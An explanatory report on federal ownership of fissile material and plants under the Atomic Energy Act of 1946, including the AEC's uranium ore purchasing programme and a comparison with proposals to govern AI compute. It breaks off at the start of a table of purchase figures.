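# Government ownership of fissile material under the Atomic Energy Act, and whether AI compute could be owned the same way

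## Fissile material, AI compute, and the ways a state can control a scarce input

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the US nuclear industry under public ownership. It created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the legal owner of all fissionable material in the United States: plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the Commission judged able to release large amounts of energy in a nuclear chain reaction. The Commission also owned nearly every plant that could produce such material. Congress ended this public monopoly in stages between 1954 and 1998.

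Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this arrangement. The most capable AI systems need very large amounts of compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs them, which comes from specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Some writers want governments to handle those chips as they handle bomb material; *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses enriched uranium as the model. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025) found 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She sorts them under four headings: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these is specifically about public ownership of the input, although the first includes the postwar plans to hand all dangerous nuclear activity to an international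 body. Yet the United States tried public ownership at home for years, across a whole industry. Judging whether anything similar could work for compute requires knowing what the state owned and why owning it mattered.

### Uranium, plutonium and the bomb

A nuclear explosive works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split other nuclei. Physicists call a material fissile if slow neutrons can split its nuclei. The 1946 Act uses the word "fissionable", which this report treats as covering the same substances. The two that matter here are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers identify isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ only in how many neutrons they contain.

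Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which is too little uranium-235 for a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. This is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to exploit a weight difference of about 1%. The US Department of Energy, in *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), describes gaseous diffusion, which American plants used from the 1940s until the early 2000s, and the gas centrifuge, which has since replaced it. Both methods begin by turning the uranium into a gas. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each barrier separates very little, so the gas passes through hundreds of stages. In a centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder throws the heavier molecules outwards. Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units.

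Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%. Above 20% it counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is typically at 90% or more. A kilogram at 90% holds as much uranium-235 as nearly 130 kilograms of natural uranium, and a real plant needs more than that because it can't recover all the uranium-235. Enrichment is harder to regulate because an operator can reconfigure a commercial plant that makes reactor fuel to make bomb material (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*, 2009).

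Plutonium is a second route. It barely exists in nature, but some of the uranium in a running reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. Operators then remove the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But the spent fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work behind heavy shielding, using remote-handling equipment.

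Either way, building a bomb requires a very large factory. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending on the American wartime bomb programme at $1.89 billion, in the money of the time, up to the end of 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates from the same figures that about 80% went on the plants that produced fissile material, chiefly at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. One diffusion plant at Oak Ridge cost almost seven times as much as Los Alamos. Wellerstein thinks Germany's physicists were not so far behind, but the country never came near a bomb because nobody there turned the physics into an industrial programme.

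Cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a design problem can be hard but cheap to solve. From the viewpoint of a government trying to stop others from building weapons, obtaining fissile material is the hardest step because ingenuity and knowledge can't replace it. Knowledge of bomb design has spread much further than bombs have, but every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the shortage of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building weapons.

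The material can also be counted, at least roughly. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world has about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. States without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes of the uranium and 47 tonnes of the plutonium, and nearly all of that plutonium belongs to Japan.

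### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began using GPUs for AI in earnest around 2010 to 2012. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use the term only for high-end data-centre chips used for AI, which excludes the chips in phones, laptops and games consoles.

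The operations are used to build and run AI models. A modern AI model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, chips pass large quantities of text, images or other data through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. One chip would take far too long, so developers connect many into a training cluster that works as a single machine. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, a notable new cluster had 20,000 chips and drew more than 25 megawatts. Clusters have grown a great deal since. Emily Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and equates that number with only one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

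The training run produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and running a single copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Serving millions of customers, however, takes thousands of chips.

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compare these four inputs and the trained model that results. They ask how easily an outsider can notice each one (detectability), how easily its holder can keep others from using it (excludability), how well one can measure it (quantifiability), and how few producers it comes from (supply-chain concentration).

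| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the judgements of researchers who favour governing AI through compute, and nobody has measured them, but the reasons behind the first column are reasonably sound. A big cluster fills an industrial building and needs a large power connection. Two users cannot run different jobs on the same processing capacity at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Chips come in whole numbers and have published specifications. Algorithms are harder to control because they are ideas. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the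 RSA encryption method and failed. Detectability is the weakest of the four ratings, since satellite pictures can reveal a data centre without revealing what its machines are computing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

### Five forms of control

A government can control a scarce input without owning it. Legal title, physical possession and use are separate, and different forms of control affect different ones.

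- Owning the input: the state holds title, whoever has the thing in hand. Under the 1946 Act a university could keep plutonium in its laboratory for research, but the plutonium belonged to the AEC.
- Being its only buyer: private firms produce the input and have one customer. American uranium miners sold their ore to the AEC.
- Allocating it: the state decides who receives how much, while title passes between private firms as usual. The Controlled Materials Plan of the Second World War divided up steel, copper and aluminium in this way.
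- Licensing its holders: private parties may own and use the input only with official permission, which the state can refuse or withdraw. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans a bill that would require licences to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).
- Tracking it: the state knows where the input is and who has it, and otherwise leaves it alone. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, will require some foreign data-centre companies to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

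The five forms of control are harder to separate in practice than on paper. The other four depend on tracking, because a state cannot ration or license what it cannot find, and title to material that nobody has counted is of little use. But tracking alone only provides information. Infobae points out that a location check can show that a chip is not where it should be but cannot switch it off. Governments also tend to use several forms at once. The statute that gave the AEC title to plutonium also required a licence for most transfers of uranium ore and let the Commission demand reports on who held it. So even if control of nuclear material worked, ownership may not have been the reason.

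### How far the comparison holds

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four similarities between nuclear material and advanced chips: both have civil and military uses, require heavy capital investment, come in measurable quantities, and pass through a supply chain with few producers. Chips may be easier to control because their supply chain is more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. This bottleneck would matter less if AI chips made in less advanced factories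 performed nearly as well, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether their performance would be lower by a factor of 1.3 or a factor of 5.

It is less clear what in AI corresponds to the uranium. A training run does not consume or transform chips, so they are an imperfect match for uranium, although the slogan pairs the two. Sastry and colleagues admit that a chip is more like a centrifuge: data goes in, a model comes out, and the data centre is the enrichment plant. On that reading, government ownership of clusters would correspond to the AEC's ownership of production plants, and title to model weights would correspond to its title to plutonium. Owning weights is much less promising, because they are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judges that AI projects fall far short of the security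 needed to keep hostile states out.

The most common objection to the comparison, as Hatz reports it, is that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology while AI is useful throughout the economy. Highly enriched uranium has few uses beyond weapons, naval reactors and some research reactors, whereas chips have millions of ordinary uses. Limiting controls to the most advanced AI chips would partly answer this objection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an estimate that these make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls need not affect personal laptops. The more serious problem is that these advanced chips also answer customers' questions and run firms' software. According to Sastry and colleagues, most AI compute is used to operate models rather than train them. The AEC displaced no comparable trade when it took title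 to the country's plutonium.

Chips also lose their usefulness faster than fissile material. France says it will make any new warheads it needs from material it took out of its arsenal in the 1990s, IPFM reports, and that material will work as well as it did then. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so firms replace chips within years, and a government that bought up today's stock would soon own obsolete hardware. But a state that controlled only new production would before long control most of the compute worth having, without having to take existing chips from their owners. Better algorithms would weaken that control somewhat, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues expect better algorithms and cheaper hardware to erode many compute controls over time.

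A laboratory must possess plutonium to use it, but most people who use AI chips rent remote access to machines that a cloud company holds. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes Chinese firms that rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad because American rules stop them from buying the chips outright. Ownership, possession and use can therefore belong to three parties in three countries, and a law that determines only who owns the chips may not change who uses them. However, the cloud company can cut off a customer within moments, which no one could do to a laboratory that already holds plutonium.

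Uranium and plutonium are easier to detect at borders than chips because they are radioactive. But manufacturers can build security mechanisms into chips, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that this makes AI chips far more manageable than uranium. These mechanisms would help control only the chips that have them.

Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite such differences, because it is worth knowing if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But making the comparison requires first separating the parts of the nuclear policy. The AEC held title, bought ore, issued licences and kept accounts in the same years, and wartime planners had already directed whole industries without owning the metal they used. Which of the five forms of control made the nuclear policy work? Which could a state still apply to chips that private firms already own in large numbers and use every day?

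## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946: how the federal government took title

President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Most of its rules on ownership are in section 5, which covers fissionable material, and section 4, which covers the plants that make it. Private parties could not own any fissionable material, and the only plants they could own were small ones for research. Congress combined both rules with licences, inspections and limits on use, so the effect of federal title alone is harder to identify.

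### Title to the material

In section 5(a)(2), Congress made all "right, title, and interest" in fissionable material under American jurisdiction the property of the Commission. The words "now or hereafter produced" extended this to future material, so plutonium that a laboratory made in 1950 would be federal property, whoever had paid for the work. Title passed "by virtue of this Act", so the Commission did not have to buy the material, go to court or send anyone to collect it to become the owner.

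The Commission could also designate further materials as fissionable, which made existing stocks of them federal property. Natural uranium and thorium were source material, which private firms could still own.

Congress promised "just compensation", the US Constitution's standard for taking private property, to three groups: people who owned fissionable material when the Act passed, people who owned a substance that the Commission later classed as fissionable, and people who lawfully produced fissionable material in privately financed research. Anyone who made plutonium illegally or with federal money had no claim under this clause.

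Under section 13, the Commission itself decided how much to pay. An owner who thought the amount too low received half of it and could sue the government for any further sum a court considered just. Congress gave no formula for the price, and a court would have had trouble finding one, because courts usually ask what a willing buyer would pay and private buyers could no longer lawfully acquire plutonium.

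It is unclear whether the Commission ever paid anyone for fissionable material on these terms. There cannot have been many claimants, because the federal government had made nearly all of the material itself. The law review article *Nuclear Power* recounts that the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that built the bomb, had conducted the entire atomic energy programme up to that point. Section 9 required the President to transfer what the government already owned to the new Commission: the fissionable material, the weapons and their parts, the plants, the technical information, the patents and the contracts. Title to all of this only moved from one part of the federal government to another, so section 5(a)(2) mainly settled who would own material produced in the future.

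Private inventors, however, did hold some patents. In section 11 Congress revoked every patent on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for using it in weapons, and told the Commission to set up a Patent Compensation Board to hear the owners' claims. Congress provided no such board for fissionable material, presumably because it expected few claims.

### Possession as a separate offence

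Federal title alone would not stop someone from keeping plutonium, so Congress made unauthorised possession a crime in section 5(a)(3). The ban took effect sixty days after the Act did, which gave anyone who already held material time to surrender it or get permission. After that, nobody could legally possess or transfer fissionable material without the Commission's authorisation.

The same clause banned private imports and exports. It also banned anyone from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing fissionable material outside the United States, so an American company could not escape the Act by building a plant abroad. A wilful offender faced up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The maximum rose to twenty years and $20,000 if the offender meant to give a foreign nation an advantage. An offender who meant to injure the United States could receive life imprisonment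 or death, but only if the jury recommended it.

These bans applied to every "person", which Congress defined to include all federal agencies except the Commission. The Army therefore could not keep a stock of plutonium on its own authority. Only the President could direct the Commission to deliver material or finished weapons to the armed forces. Government title thus kept the material out of private ownership and required the armed forces to get their bombs through a civilian agency.

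### Plants, and the exception for small ones

Section 4 made the Commission the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, with one exception. A private party could own a facility that was useful for research and development and produced the material too slowly to give its operator enough for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

The condition about speed is a threshold of scale, and one can write it as a simple inequality. Let *r* be the amount of material that the facility could make in a year, *T* the reasonable period in years, and *M* the amount that one weapon needs. A research facility could stay in private hands if

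*r* × *T* < *M*.

Suppose that a weapon needed 6 kilograms of plutonium and that the Commission considered two years a reasonable period. A university could then own a reactor able to make 2 kilograms a year but not one able to make 4. These numbers are illustrative. Congress specified none in the Act and left the judgement to the Commission.

The test depends on what a facility could produce, so an owner could not keep a large reactor by promising to run it below capacity. If weapon designers learned to make a bomb with less plutonium, *M* would fall, and some facilities that had been small enough for private ownership would no longer qualify, without a new vote in Congress. A limit stated in kilograms, or in numbers of AI chips, would go out of date as designs improved. But a rule of this kind works only if the agency that applies it knows how much is enough, and in 1946 the Commission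 knew because it made the bombs.

The test applied to each operator's capacity separately, so ten universities could each own a reactor below the threshold and together produce enough for a weapon. Congress dealt with this through other clauses. The Commission owned any plutonium from those reactors, and a university needed permission to keep what it produced. Under Section 10, the Commission also had to require regular reports on such production and provide for frequent inspections.

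The Act itself vested title to fissile material in the Commission, but it did not do the same for private plants. Instead, it made unauthorised ownership of a plant unlawful and gave the Commission power to buy, requisition or condemn one, with just compensation. Equipment manufacturers remained private, but section 4(e) required a licence to make, transfer or acquire a production facility, except for research. The definition of a facility included important parts specially designed for one, so a company that made only the barriers for a diffusion plant also needed a licence.

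### Private firms in federal plants

The Commission owned the large plants but hired contractors to run them. Section 4 allowed it to contract with private parties to produce fissionable material in federal facilities, and to continue wartime contracts. Under this government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the government had title to the plant and all the fissionable material produced there, while the contractor supplied the managers, engineers and workers.

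*Official History of the USAEC 1950 60* describes a briefing at which Snapp, speaking for the Commission, told Dwight Eisenhower that du Pont, General Electric, Union Carbide and Westinghouse were among the companies operating its plants and laboratories. These were some of the largest corporations in the country. The New Republic (1947) called the Commission, with all that it controlled, the biggest single industrial enterprise in the United States, ahead of General Motors and U.S. Steel.

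Congress required every production contract to bar the contractor from subcontracting any of the work without the Commission's permission. The contractor also had to make reports, accept frequent inspections by Commission employees and follow the Commission's safety and security rules. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to check the background of anyone who would see secret data. The President, not the contractor, decided how much to produce, and did so at least once a year.

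The Atomic Energy Commission could award contracts without advertising for bids if it certified that defence and security required this, and it could pay in advance. Public ownership took the plants off local tax rolls, because Congress exempted the Commission's property from state and local taxes. Congress let the Commission make payments to the affected states and towns in place of property taxes.

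Private firms were extensively involved by the mid-1950s. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* cites a task force, one of several that advised the government on its organisation under former president Herbert Hoover, which found that contractors operated all of the Commission's nuclear plants. In 1954 the Commission awarded nearly 18,000 prime contracts to more than 5,000 firms, which awarded over 375,000 subcontracts. The Mises Institute, which argues for free markets, takes these figures as a sign that the government had come to see private enterprise as more efficient. The figures don't settle whether it was, because no private nuclear industry existed for comparison, but the use of contractors does show that a government can own an industry without having the staff to run it.

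The firms possessed the material and most of the practical knowledge of how to make it, but they could not sell the material, stockpile it or decide who received it. A contractor that wanted to leave the business could take no plutonium with it, and the government could replace the contractor without buying a factory.

### Borrowing material from the Commission

Private nuclear research would have ended if the Commission had kept all fissionable material to itself, so section 5(a)(4) let it distribute the material to outsiders "without prejudice to its continued ownership". Recipients were in effect borrowing the material, and the Commission could choose whether to charge them.

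Applicants could ask for material for research, medical therapy, or other uses that the Commission had licensed. No applicant could receive enough to build a weapon. Within that limit, Congress required the Commission to distribute enough material to permit "widespread independent research and development activity" as far as practicable. The Commission could still set aside what it needed for itself, which gave it considerable discretion because it devoted almost all its resources to weapons in its early years.

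Congress also required the Commission to recall material from anyone who broke its safety standards, violated the law, or used the material in a way not described in the application. A scientist who obtained uranium-235 for one experiment and used it for another could lose it.

Government title made it easier to get the material back. If the university had owned its plutonium under a licence, the government could still have imposed the same quantity limit, inspections and safety rules. But if it had then withdrawn the licence, the university would have owned something it could not lawfully keep, and the government might have had to pay for it. Because the plutonium was only on loan, the government could recall it without buying it. Creditors of a bankrupt laboratory could not claim the plutonium either, because the laboratory did not own it. The limits on quantity and use, which did most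 to prevent a private bomb, did not depend on title.

Commercial users faced a much longer procedure under section 7. They needed a licence to use fissionable material or to make equipment that used it. Before the Commission could issue one, it had to conclude that some non-military use had become practical and write a report to the President on that use and its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President sent the report to Congress with his recommendations. The Commission then had to wait ninety days while Congress was in session before issuing any licence for that use, which gave Congress a chance to change the law before an industry grew up.

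Congress gave the government a monopoly over fissile material and wrote licensing rules to prevent private monopolies among those who used it. Licences had a fixed term, and the Commission could revoke them at any time. The Commission could not give one company exclusive rights, and it had to refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, if the licensed activity might foster a monopoly. Licensees also had to share technical data with the Commission so that others could enter the field.

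Another sentence in section 7 mattered more in practice. It barred licences for any activity that produced fissionable material along the way, except small-scale research. Every ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium, so an electricity company could not own a nuclear power station, even after the Commission reported to Congress. It could only buy energy that the Commission's own reactors gave off as a by-product. Snapp reminded Eisenhower of this restriction, and the *Official History* notes that industry could hardly play a major role unless the law changed. Congress changed the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* but kept federal title to the material.

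### Why ownership and not licences

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress required licences for transferring uranium ore and for manufacturing production equipment. Why did it insist that the government own plutonium, rather than license that too?

In his February 1946 *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, President Truman (1946) wrote that the government "must be the exclusive owner and producer of fissionable materials". He conceded that a government monopoly had disadvantages, but thought them small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce substances that affected the safety of the whole nation. He also called the benefits of atomic energy the heritage of the people, and wanted the government to license private patents widely so that many firms could develop devices that used atomic energy.

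Truman's argument is incomplete because he compares public ownership with private ownership but never considers private ownership under a strict licence. If the danger lies in what someone might do with plutonium, a licence that limits the amount and the use addresses it directly. His letter contains a better reason for government ownership, although he does not connect it to title. He wanted the Commission to be able to carry out any international agreement on atomic energy at once. A government that already owned all the plants and fissile material could place them under international control without buying them from private owners first. Congress prepared for such an agreement in section 8, under which any later international arrangement would override conflicting parts of the Act.

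The fullest case for public ownership came from the plan for such an agreement, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which the US government published in March 1946. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state who chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal, who led the committee's board of consultants. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would itself carry out the dangerous activities, from uranium mining to plutonium production, instead of leaving them to individual nations.

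The consultants distrusted a system that relied on inspection alone. If countries could run their own plutonium plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found one would learn very little, because it might be legal. He would have to measure what went in and out and judge whether the owner was secretly preparing for war. His job would be far simpler if only the international authority could run plutonium plants, because any other plant would be a violation even before it had produced anything. Other countries would then have time to react.

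This is a good argument, but it supports a ban on private plants more than it supports government title to material. A government could prohibit every private enrichment plant and still let a hospital own a little uranium-235. The argument is also weaker inside one country, because the consultants were worried about sovereign states that might obstruct inspectors, whereas the US government could search an American company's premises and imprison its directors. At most, their report strengthened a case that many in Washington already accepted. Before it came out, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut had introduced his bill, on 20 December 1945 according to AIP, and Truman had written his letter.

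People fought more about other issues than about ownership. The first proposal, the May–Johnson bill, came from the War Department and, according to Nuclear Museum, would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over the further development of atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb programme, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified that only government control could prevent misuse. Three leading physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

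Many of their colleagues did not. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some scientists thought the "nationalization of atomic research would be a fatal error" and even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. They objected to government control of research, which is different from government title to plutonium. Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago who helped the scientists, complained that the bill would amount to judging how research is best done. The final Act partly met this concern through the duty to supply independent laboratories and the exception for small research facilities.

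McMahon's bill replaced the May–Johnson bill largely because it offered civilian control. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that Congress, and eventually Truman, came to think the earlier bill gave the military too much power. TIME's *THE CONGRESS* summed up five months of argument in the Senate committee as a dispute over whether civilians or soldiers should guard the bomb. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and a conference of the two chambers then removed most of the substantive amendments, according to Atomic Archive. Both camps took government control for granted, which was easy because there was no private plutonium industry whose owners might object.

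The patent provisions met more resistance, because private business did have something to lose from them. According to Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, critics called them "socialistic", and some warned that they would end the American patent system and free enterprise. Senator Eugene Millikin defended them as a protection for taxpayers, who would otherwise have paid for the technology while private industry profited from it. His defence is stronger for inventions made with public money during the war than for those a company might pay for later, but the Act restricted patents on both.

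James Newman, who had been counsel to McMahon's committee, and Byron Miller, who had helped write the law, described the Act as socialist in form. The description was reasonable, since the government owned the plants and the fissile material made in them, and decided how much to make. But it had not taken over a working private industry, and it left the daily operation of its plants to well-known corporations. Congress also listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among the Act's aims. In 1946 it could only hope for such competition in the uses of atomic energy, since nobody could compete to produce the material.

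### One gram of plutonium in 1948

Suppose a private university builds a small research reactor in 1948 and makes one gram of plutonium in it. The university may own the reactor, provided the Commission agrees that it is useful for research and could not produce enough material for a weapon within a reasonable time. The university needs no licence to build the reactor, because the work is research, but it does need one to receive the uranium for it, unless the amount is trivial. It must also report regularly on what it makes and let inspectors in.

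The Commission owns the plutonium as soon as it is produced. The professors who made it, the university and the donor who paid for the reactor have no title to it. The university may keep the gram in its laboratory only with the Commission's authorisation, since the sixty-day grace period ended in 1946. Any authorisation carries the usual conditions, including safety standards and the possibility of a recall.

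The university's payment depends on who financed the research. If the money was private, the Commission owes just compensation and decides the amount. For example, if the Commission offers $100 and the university wants $300, the university receives half the offer, $50, and can sue for the remaining $250, though a judge would have no market price to go by. If the Commission financed the research, the clause on compensation gives the university nothing.

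A chemist at another university now asks to borrow the gram for an experiment. Even if both laboratories have permission to work with plutonium, the Commission must approve the transfer before the physicist who made the gram can hand it over. If the physicist knowingly transfers it without asking, the penalty is up to five years in prison.

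## The Atomic Energy Commission as sole buyer of uranium ore

Plutonium became federal property as soon as anyone made it, but a prospector who dug up uranium ore could own and sell it. Congress allowed this partly because most American uranium was still undiscovered, so title to it would have been worth little to the government. The Commission needed prospectors, and they would look harder if they could profit from what they found. Ore is also less dangerous than plutonium in private hands.

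### The rules for ore

Section 5(b) of the 1946 Act regulated uranium only "after removal from its place of deposit in nature", so a miner needed no licence from the Commission to dig. Once the ore was out of the ground, nobody could transfer, receive or export it without a licence, unless the quantity was unimportant. The Commission had to refuse a licence if it thought the transfer would harm national security, so it could control who bought the ore without owning it. It could also demand reports from anyone who held ore, but not reports that would discourage independent prospecting.

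The Commission could requisition ore, or land that contained it, if it paid just compensation. It could also promise fixed prices for ore delivered within a stated time, and this power mattered far more.

The government had a stronger claan on public land, where much of the western ore lay. Congress reserved the uranium there for the United States, except where someone already held a valid mining claim. If a later landholder or leaseholder extracted more than trivial amounts of uranium, it belonged to the Commission, which could demand delivery but lost its claim if it did not. The Commission had to pay for finding and mining any uranium it demanded, plus a profit, but not for the uranium's value in the ground. If a load of ore worth $1,000 had cost $600 to find and mine, and a fair profit was $100, the Commission would owe $700.

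The reservation did not keep private miners out, though its terms might well have made a prospector hesitate. *Uranium Prospecting*, a guide that Oregon's geology department published in *The Ore.-Bin* in November 1954, said that staking a claim for uranium was no different from staking one for any other mineral. Prospectors did not have to report a discovery or sell the ore to the government, but there was hardly anyone else to sell it to.

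### Creating an industry

*Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* (Albrethsen and McGinley, 1982), written for the Department of Energy, is the fullest account of the buying programme. It gives quantities in uranium oxide (U₃O₈), the form in which mills sold uranium after extracting it from the ore. The wartime bomb project had bought about 10,000 tons of oxide. Only about 15% of it came from the United States, as a by-product of mining vanadium, a metal used to harden steel. By the end of 1946, the Colorado Plateau, the main American source, had 15 working mines with 55 men in total.

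In April 1948 the Commission started to advertise for ore. It published its offers in numbered circulars:

- Circular 1 guaranteed a minimum price for ten years for very rich ore from outside the Plateau.
- Circular 2 offered a $10,000 bonus for the first 20 tons of ore containing at least 20% oxide from a new site.
- Circular 3 set prices for ordinary Plateau ores. Circular 5 replaced it in 1949 with better ones, and the Commission raised and extended these in 1951.
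- Circular 6, from 1951, paid a further bonus on a mine's early production.

Some of these offers were worth less than they appeared. Scott and Heppenstall (1958), in *Atomic Energy*, a law review comment on the programme, point out that Circular 1 covered only ore with at least 10% oxide, a hundred times the minimum grade on the Plateau. Miners elsewhere generally had to negotiate. Scott and Heppenstall suspect that the Commission wanted to encourage exploration outside the Plateau without committing itself to a price for any ore found there. They also report that nobody had claimed the $10,000 bonus, but one company did so on 9 April 1958, two days before the offer expired, with a single truckload of ore from near Moab, Utah, that averaged almost 23% oxide.

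Besides guaranteeing prices, the Commission tested samples for free and, with state agencies and the federal roads bureau, improved more than 1,200 miles of road to mines and mills. Several hundred geologists from the Commission and the US Geological Survey searched for deposits and published their results. The Commission temporarily withdrew about 700 square miles of public land from private claims so that it could drill there. Where it found ore, it leased the land to private miners in return for a royalty and bought the ore they produced.

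Ore is bulky, so miners needed a buyer nearby. The Commission opened buying stations at eleven places, bought ore until there was enough to supply a mill, and later sold its stockpile to whoever built one. It owned only one mill, at Monticello in Utah. To get the others built, it offered contracts that usually ran for five years or more, long enough for a company to recover the cost of its plant. The price per pound of oxide covered the mill's ore, running costs and plant, plus a profit. In return, the mill delivered its whole output to the Commission, up to an annual limit, and paid independent miners at least the prices in the Commission's circulars.

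Since the Commission negotiated with each mill separately, it did not have to pay every mill the price that the highest-cost mill needed. Average prices over the life of the contracts ranged from $7.49 a pound at a large mill in New Mexico to $15.01 at a small plant in Idaho. A buyer with competitors could not easily have done this, because the lower-cost mills would have sold to someone else.

### One hundred tons of ore in 1954

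Suppose a miner on the Plateau delivers 100 tons of ore containing 0.30% uranium oxide to a buying station 60 miles away. At 2,000 pounds per ton, each ton of ore contains 6 pounds of oxide and the shipment contains 600. *The Ore.-Bin* reprinted the prices then in force, and *Uranium Hints For The Prospector And Miner* gives the allowance for transport.

| Payment | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
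| Base price | 600 lb × $3.50 | $2,100 |
| Premium for each pound above 4 per ton | 200 lb × $0.75 | $150 |
| Development allowance | 600 lb × $0.50 | $300 |
| Haulage | 100 tons × 60 miles × $0.06 | $360 |
| Bonus for a new mine | 600 lb × $3.50 | $2,100 |
| Total | | $5,010 |

The bonus doubled the base price on a mine's first 10,000 pounds of oxide, so this miner would reach that limit during the seventeenth such shipment. After that, each load of the same size would earn $2,910.

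For ore with between 4 and 10 pounds of oxide per ton, the payment per ton before haulage and bonus was

3.50*g* + 0.75(*g* − 4) + 0.50*g* = 4.75*g* − 3,

where *g* is the number of pounds of oxide in a ton of ore. At 6 pounds this comes to $25.50. Ore with only 2 pounds per ton earned a lower base price of $1.50 a pound and brought in $4 a ton, so three times as much uranium earned more than six times as much money. The difference made sense for the buyer, because a mill has to crush and treat three times as much of the poorer rock to get the same amount of uranium.

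The Commission attached conditions to its payments. Circular 5, as Bryant printed it in a Utah newspaper in 1949, excluded ore with more than 6% lime because lime interfered with processing. Miners who took the development allowance had to spend it on exploring or developing their property, and those who sold more than 1,000 tons a year had to prove they had done so.

### The boom on the Colorado Plateau

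In July 1952 Charles Steen, a geologist from Texas who had run out of money, drilled into a thick layer of rich ore south-east of Moab. He had searched without a Geiger counter, in an area that many government geologists considered unpromising. He called the mine Mi Vida, became a millionaire, and built a mill at Moab with his partners. The mill later passed to the Atlas Corporation, and by 1970 it had sold the Commission 38.5 million pounds of uranium oxide. Another prospector, Vernon Pick, sold his mine to Atlas in August 1954 for $9 million in cash and stock, according to Power Magazine.

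Such stories drew thousands of people to the desert. McKelvey, in *Search for Uranium in the United States*, a Geological Survey paper, found the number of prospectors and miners difficult to estimate, but put the number of government and industry geologists looking for uranium at about 500. The Nautilus Institute (2012) reports 1,017 mines in operation by 1960. Scott and Heppenstall report that mines and mills together employed more than 8,000 people by the late 1950s, and that known ore reserves had grown from about 2 million tons in 1948 to more than 78 million.

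The Commission's purchases from mills in selected fiscal years (July to June) show how quickly production responded. Albrethsen and McGinley took the figures from the Commission's records.

| Fiscal year | Uranium oxide bought (tons) | Average price per pound | Total paid ($ million) |
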